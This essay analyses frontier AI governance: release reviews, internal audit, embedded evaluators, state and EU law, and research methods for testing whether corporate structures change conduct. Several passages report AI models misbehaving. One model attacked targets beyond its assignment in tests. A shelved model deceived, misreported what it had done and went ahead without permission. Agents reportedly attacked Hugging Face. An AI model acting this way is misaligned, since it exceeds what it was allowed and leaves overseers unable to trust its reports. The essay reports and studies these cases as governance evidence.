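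In August, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's filters for hacking requests. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

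The institute published this result on 28 September, 25 days after the release. OpenAI may have seen it much earlier and taken it into account, and the filters exist partly to prevent such attacks. But customers and the public could not have used the result to question the release beforehand.

A release can also change after approval. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the model's system card about "dots", which it describes as always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). The framework requires a new review when a significant change in how people use a model makes the earlier reports out of date. An agent that runs all day has more chances to exceed its instructions than a chatbot that answers one question at a time, so dots are a good candidate for such a review.

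### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

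These faults in behaviour would not by themselves put a model above one of the framework's capability thresholds, which concern how much harm a model could do. Behaviour matters when safeguards are assessed, since a company can argue that a dangerous model is safe to release partly because it follows instructions and shows few signs of deception. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as the critical-level model it was meant to replace, its test results would have weakened that argument.

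Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI faced a trade-off in training the model, because a model trained to persist may also persist when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI had also revised some of its alignment tests shortly beforehand. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the revised tests to that model's system card, which allows a comparison on the same tests. Otherwise, a new model could look worse than the old one just because the tests had changed.

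OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence of internal restraint than the restricted release, because the company gave up an entire launch just before its annual developer conference. The decision was easier, though, because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale and shelving one model did not stop the rest of the GPT-6.1 series. OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and its website also lists a GPT-6.1 Sol.

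OpenAI disclosed in November that its September halt to training and evaluating its most capable models had lasted 11 days. The halt was therefore still in force when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Fixing the model's behaviour would probably have required more training, which would have been hard to finish by October even without the halt.

The faults were also bad for business, because customers do not want an agent that acts without permission and then misdescribes what it did. Product managers and safety staff had reason to agree, so the decision doesn't show what would happen if customers loved a model that safety staff considered too dangerous.

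Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear whether she proposed it, whether Altman made it himself or whether anyone disagreed. No public account credits the Safety and Security Committee with the decision, and the committee is not known to have required the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. Both cases show that OpenAI can limit or cancel a release, but nobody is known to have overruled a chief executive who wanted to go ahead in either case.

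### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Directors can overrule an executive only if they find out what is wrong. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed that frontier developers adopt the "three lines" model, which many banks and other large companies use to keep their boards informed:

- **First line:** the teams that do the work and manage its risks. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and product teams.
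- **Second line:** specialists in risk, safety or compliance who advise the first line and challenge its decisions.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who check whether the other two work as promised. They report to the board, usually through a committee, and not to the managers whose work they examine.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk procedures that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. The auditors would check, for example, whether the advisory group was told about every failed test, whether anyone altered a report under pressure, and whether staff carried out the safeguards the chief executive relied on. They would not decide whether a model is safe to release.

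Auditors can't examine everything, so they take samples. If staff mishandle a fraction q of safety alerts and an auditor checks n alerts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one mishandled alert is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An auditor who samples 30 alerts has a 96% chance of finding a fault that affects one alert in ten, but only a 26% chance of finding one that affects one in a hundred. An audit is therefore likely to find a procedure that regularly fails, but much less likely to catch a single ignored warning that leads to a disaster.

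Audits are also limited by their timing. An annual audit would probably have missed the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors might have discovered that warnings did not reach the right people if they had tested the alert system beforehand by planting a false warning and tracking it.

The second line also needs some independence. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 and that the company placed his department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. He has a point, because many of the best opportunities to make a model safe come during training. But the safety staff now report to someone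 who is also responsible for the research they are supposed to challenge.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have only these two accounts, but an auditor reporting to the foundation could establish what had changed and whether the advisory group still received evidence of the same quality.

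Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Such auditors are very hard to hire in AI, because few people understand both auditing and model training, and developers can offer most of those who do better-paid jobs in research.

In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto described how the three lines had failed at banks. Risk-takers had the wrong incentives, and the second line lacked independence and skill. Arndorfer and Minto proposed treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line that shares information with the internal auditors.

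The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet trade, does not. Even where a developer has internal auditors, they may spend most of their time on financial controls, so an investor can't assume that they have ever examined a release decision.

### What embedded evaluators can do

Embedded evaluators could provide something like the fourth line. With access close to an employee's, they can read internal discussions and follow a problem for months. A tester who receives a nearly finished model can measure what it does, but learns little about how the company trained it or which warnings staff dismissed.

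Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to admitting such evaluators. They promised access, but neither company is known to have given an evaluator the right to stop a release. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, in which a check was dropped and evidence was redacted, gives some idea of the limits on what outsiders can examine and publish.

Some secrecy is legitimate, because a full report could help rivals or hackers. But readers who can see an evaluator's conclusion and not the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's reputation. An evaluator who depends on the company for continued access also has a reason to soften criticism.

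Developers could give embedded evaluators more power without letting them veto a release. They could promise not to release a model until the evaluator had delivered a report, and let the evaluator take urgent concerns straight to the people who already have the authority to intervene. Those people would be the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI and the trustees at Anthropic.

### What laws and agreements require

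Governments and voluntary agreements have begun to set rules for developers' internal governance, but few of these rules give anyone outside the company direct power over releases.

| Rule | What it requires inside the company | Can it halt a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Signatories assign responsibility for managing, monitoring, overseeing and checking risks | Yes, in Europe. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
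| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a framework, including their internal governance practices | No. The state can seek fines for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar published frameworks and incident reports | No. The state can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Protections for whistleblowers that match California's, among other duties | No known power to halt a release |
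| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No. The accord is voluntary |

The European code comes closest to requiring three lines of defence. Its signatories must give someone responsibility for independent assurance, with support from an internal audit function or an equivalent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still binds both.

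Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so it would normally act after customers had begun using the model. It also couldn't stop a developer from using the model internally in the United States.

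OpenAI has given formal responsibility for overseeing these risks in the EU to the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. It sends important changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* to them and to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight. The arrangement gives European officials identifiable people to question. But a parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, so they are poorly placed to resist a launch that the parent's executives want.

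California's law gives a developer's own rules some legal force. A large developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Such a fine would hardly deter a developer, but an official finding that it had broken its own safety rules could do more damage with customers and investors.

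How much the law can enforce also depends on what the developer promised. If OpenAI released a model without documenting why the risk was acceptable, it would break a fairly clear rule in its framework. If the chief executive documented a weak reason and accepted the risk, the state would have a much harder case to make.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and the final version dropped that ban. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but these reports come too late to prevent the incidents.

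Governments may also influence releases informally. Yeniçağ writes that OpenAI obtained official approval before releasing GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. None of the three state laws requires such approval, so this may have been a voluntary arrangement with the federal government. A company that depends on officials for contracts and goodwill could find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release. Outsiders would have no published standard for judging the request or the approval.

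The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House is closer to the proposals for internal audit than to a licensing system. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and AP reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. OpenAI already has a safety committee that can halt releases, so the auditor is the main addition there. The accord would formally add more at Meta and xAI, since neither has a board committee known to decide on releases.

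The effect of this depends on details that a voluntary accord can't enforce. An auditor that management hires, pays and can replace has a reason to avoid awkward findings. Directors on a committee at Meta or SpaceX would still owe their seats to Zuckerberg or Musk. The auditor would be more useful if it reported to people management could not dismiss and checked actual release decisions as well as the written procedures for making them.

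## How to test whether a structure or incentive changed conduct

A developer can set up a board committee or hire an outside auditor without changing its conduct. To show that such a step made a difference, researchers would have to know what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe. They can still narrow down the answer by comparing many companies on the same points or by studying individual decisions closely.

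### Checking promises against acts

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024 as evidence. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

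The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the individual scores.)

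One indicator, closely related to internal control, measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company must name such a team and give it adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not, despite their high total scores.

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

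The audit has no baseline, which is its main weakness as a test of whether the commitments changed conduct. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose their actions, partly to show whether the commitments changed anything.

The scores are also weak evidence about the effect of legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a mission body, averaged 81.7%, compared with 70.8% for the other four members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. That gap equals about three of the 30 indicators, fewer than the roughly seven per company on which the two scorers initially disagreed.

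### Grading companies and grading documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 covers more than companies' promises. The Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ to F, against written standards. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+.

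On governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, failed. These grades depend less on ownership and boards than their title suggests, because three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and only one covers the company's structure and mandate. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's trust contributed to its B.

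Using that B to show that the trust works would also be circular, since reviewers could have given Anthropic credit simply for having the trust. The risk assessment grades are more useful because they concern tests the companies ran. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, although very different people control them. These grades don't suggest that a mission body leads to better testing, but they are too coarse to rule out a difference.

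The Index also includes an indicator for whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the Institute itself organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, many based on practice in aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could improve their frameworks a good deal without writing new kinds of provisions.

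The table shows how the three methods rate the same five developers.

| Developer | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Index grade for governance, 2026 | Score for governance in the safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C− | 12% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | 16% |

In the last column, xAI scores higher than Google DeepMind, although the Index's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with good practices but a vague document can score below one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework promised to share evaluation results.

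A company can change its framework's score by rewriting the document, even if its engineers do nothing differently. Anthropic's score of 49% is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. Framework ratings are therefore more useful for finding out what a regulator or customer could hold a company to than for measuring its conduct.

### A costly choice: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Promises are easy to make, so researchers learn more when a company gives up something valuable to keep one. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

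Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In March, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it forbid contractors to use Claude in their government work.

Anthropic challenged both. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to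 ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ruling covers the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it, not the whole federal government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request.

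The judges could set Anthropic's motives aside, but a researcher testing its structure can't. Let c be the cost that a company expects from refusing a deal, b any benefit it expects from refusing, such as a better reputation with customers and recruits, and v the value it places on the principle itself. It refuses when:

v + b > c, or v > c − b

A refusal therefore shows only that the principle was worth more to the company than c − b. If c were just the $200 million contract, the principle need not have been worth much. Anthropic took in that amount in about 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026, although it was smaller when it refused. A modest gain in reputation could have made up for the loss.

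The full cost of refusing the Pentagon's terms is much higher. Anthropic warned investors, Nolan reports, that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic may not have foreseen all of this when it refused in February. Still being in court in November is better evidence of its commitment than the original refusal, because by then it knew what refusing had cost and could presumably have ended the dispute by accepting the terms.

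They are much weaker evidence about the trust or the founders' votes. Dario Amodei may have refused because of his own convictions, and a chief executive with the same convictions might have refused at an ordinary company. His investors had little power to replace him, which probably made it easier to keep refusing. Nothing on the public record shows that the trustees asked for the refusal or had to defend it. The structure allowed the decision, but that doesn't establish that it caused the decision.

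The refusal also concerned only two uses of a finished product, so it is poor evidence of how Anthropic trains or tests its models. It was not a refusal of all military work, and some of the Index's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". According to the Future of Life Institute, when a journalist asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

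The main weakness of studying costly choices is that outsiders are more likely to hear about the dramatic ones. If Anthropic had quietly given in to another customer, outsiders would probably not know about it.

### Process tracing: why the board dismissed Altman

Process tracing starts with one event and several possible explanations for it. Researchers work out what they would expect to find if each explanation were true, then look for evidence that fits one much better than the others. In a 1997 guide to research methods, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished two especially useful kinds of test. In a hoop test, an explanation fails if the expected evidence is missing, but passing proves little. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the explanation, while not finding it does little to weaken it.

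The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is a good test case because the rival explanations have different implications for governance. The directors may have feared what OpenAI was building, stopped believing what Altman told them, or acted out of personal conflict with him. The table gives a judgement of how well five pieces of evidence fit each explanation.

| Evidence | Safety fears | Distrust | Personal conflict |
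|---|---|---|---|
| The directors are not known to have halted any model or training run | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
| Ilya Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence, and his memo accused Altman of lying | Possible | Expected | Less likely |
| Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati | Neutral | Slightly surprising | Expected |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness | Possible | Expected | Possible |
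| Toner said that Altman had misled other directors to push her off the board | Neutral | Expected | Expected |

Toner made that last claim in a 2024 podcast interview. It can't be used to tell distrust from conflict, because if it is true, Altman gave her both a personal grievance and a reason to doubt his honesty.

The law firm WilmerHale's finding that trust had broken down is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the new directors who oversaw its review had reason to welcome a conclusion that safety was not the issue. Emmett Shear, whom the old directors had hired as interim chief executive, said publicly that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He had better access to their reasons, but he also needed to calm the staff.

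Researchers can make such judgements explicit with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each explanation's initial probability by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. The calculation below starts each explanation at one third and uses the first two rows of the table with invented probabilities.

| | Safety fears | Distrust | Personal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the directors would halt nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
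| Chance of a year's work leading to a memo about lying | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Share of the total, 0.80 | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The numbers are guesses, but stating them lets a critic dispute a specific one, for example by arguing that the directors had only a few chaotic days in charge after the dismissal and could hardly have halted anything. Raising the first figure from 0.2 to 0.6 to account for this still puts distrust first, but by a smaller margin, with 50% against 25% each for safety fears and personal conflict.

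The calculation assumes only one explanation is true, which is probably too simple. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had misled Murati about a safety review, and Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The directors may have distrusted him about many things and worried most when safety was involved.

An ordinary board can also dismiss a chief executive it distrusts, so the dismissal alone doesn't show that OpenAI's nonprofit structure affected the directors' conduct. But according to the employees' letter, the directors said that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly have taken that position. If the letter is accurate, it is strong evidence that the structure affected how the directors weighed the consequences, though not why they acted. The signatories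 wanted those directors to resign, so their account needs support from another source.

The main weakness of process tracing is hindsight. A researcher who already knows the evidence can easily decide that a favourite explanation predicted it. Explanations that nobody thinks to list also go untested.

### Few companies, chosen structures and secret outcomes

All four methods suffer from the small number of frontier developers. In the White House audit, OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Six companies can fill two places in 15 different pairs, so if every ranking were equally likely, these two would come out on top with a probability of:

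1 / 15 ≈ 6.7%

Even this ranking, the most favourable possible to mission bodies, would fall short of the 5% threshold that researchers often use for statistical significance. Adding companies helps less than it seems to, because they differ in many other ways. For example, Inflection, a public benefit corporation, scored only 36.7%, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024, which may explain the score better than its legal form does.

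Even with a hundred developers to study, researchers would have to account for selection, because cautious founders tend to choose cautious structures. Suppose that cautious founders delay four in ten risky models and other founders delay one in ten, whatever structure they have. If all the cautious founders set up trusts and nobody else does, companies with trusts will delay risky models at four times the rate of other companies, even though the trusts have no effect. Anthropic's seven founders designed its trust and also run the company, so it is hard to tell from the company's conduct whether the founders or the trust matters more.

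Changes that a company's leaders did not freely choose make better tests. In 2025, for example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. Researchers could compare some measure of OpenAI's conduct before and after the settlement, then subtract the change at a rival over the same period:

estimated effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (rival after − rival before)

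Subtracting one company's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a new law. This works only if both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a strong assumption here. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face nine months after the settlement, and OpenAI tightened its rules because of the attack. Rivals also react to each other. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic, the comparison company, to search its own records.

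Secrecy makes conduct hard to measure. When a safety team persuades executives not to train a model, the public usually sees nothing. OpenAI's safety committee twice requested a delay, and outsiders learned of this only because its chair testified in a lawsuit about donations. If Google DeepMind's councils had blocked two models, people outside Google might not know. A structure that makes a company more open can therefore appear to restrain the company more than it actually does.

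### Registers and predictions made in advance

Decision registers would help with secrecy and small numbers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer record every important decision before acting on it. The entry would show who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full register, while the public would get a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior employees could object safely.

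The developer would also publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, and how many were changed or stopped as a result. The number changed after a challenge is the most informative, in their view, because good control often works before a decision has to be stopped. A high number of stops could mean that supervisors are alert or that earlier checks are poor.

A register would give researchers hundreds of decisions to study instead of a handful of companies. Suppose 10% of decisions change after a challenge under the old board and 20% do under the new one. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 200 decisions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a large developer can make hundreds of decisions before a single release, it could reach that number fairly quickly. But decisions within one company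 influence each other, so researchers would need more than 200 per period, and the result would still describe only that company.

Staff could undermine a register of important decisions by recording objections after the decision, or by defining "important" so narrowly that awkward choices never appear. Under the proposal, the supervisor would try to prevent this by keeping the original timestamps and checking a sample of entries. Each developer would also publish a governance map showing who holds each power and who can override them. Researchers could compare the maps from before and after a change of board to see whether the change had moved any real authority.

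Researchers can start recording predictions now, without any developer's cooperation. Greg Brockman estimates that OpenAI will probably be ready to list its shares in 2027, so there is still time to set a baseline. People who expect the listing to weaken safety and people who don't could agree now on what to measure, such as the number of days between OpenAI's receiving an outside evaluator's results and releasing the model, or the number of delays its safety committee requests in a year. Each side would also write down which result would count against its view.

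Suppose a critic of the listing gives a 70% chance that the gap between evaluation and release will shrink by at least a quarter in the following year, and a supporter gives 20%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the gap shrinks that much, the critic scores 0.09 and the supporter 0.64, with lower scores being better. One result would prove little, but scoring forecasts about several listings and changes of directors would gradually show whose view of these structures was more accurate.

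It is too late to record predictions before Anthropic's listing, but not before its next change of directors or the first departure of a founder. Some of the most interesting outcomes, such as the board refusing to approve a training run, would remain secret. Embedded evaluators could hold sealed predictions about these outcomes and report only which predictions came true.
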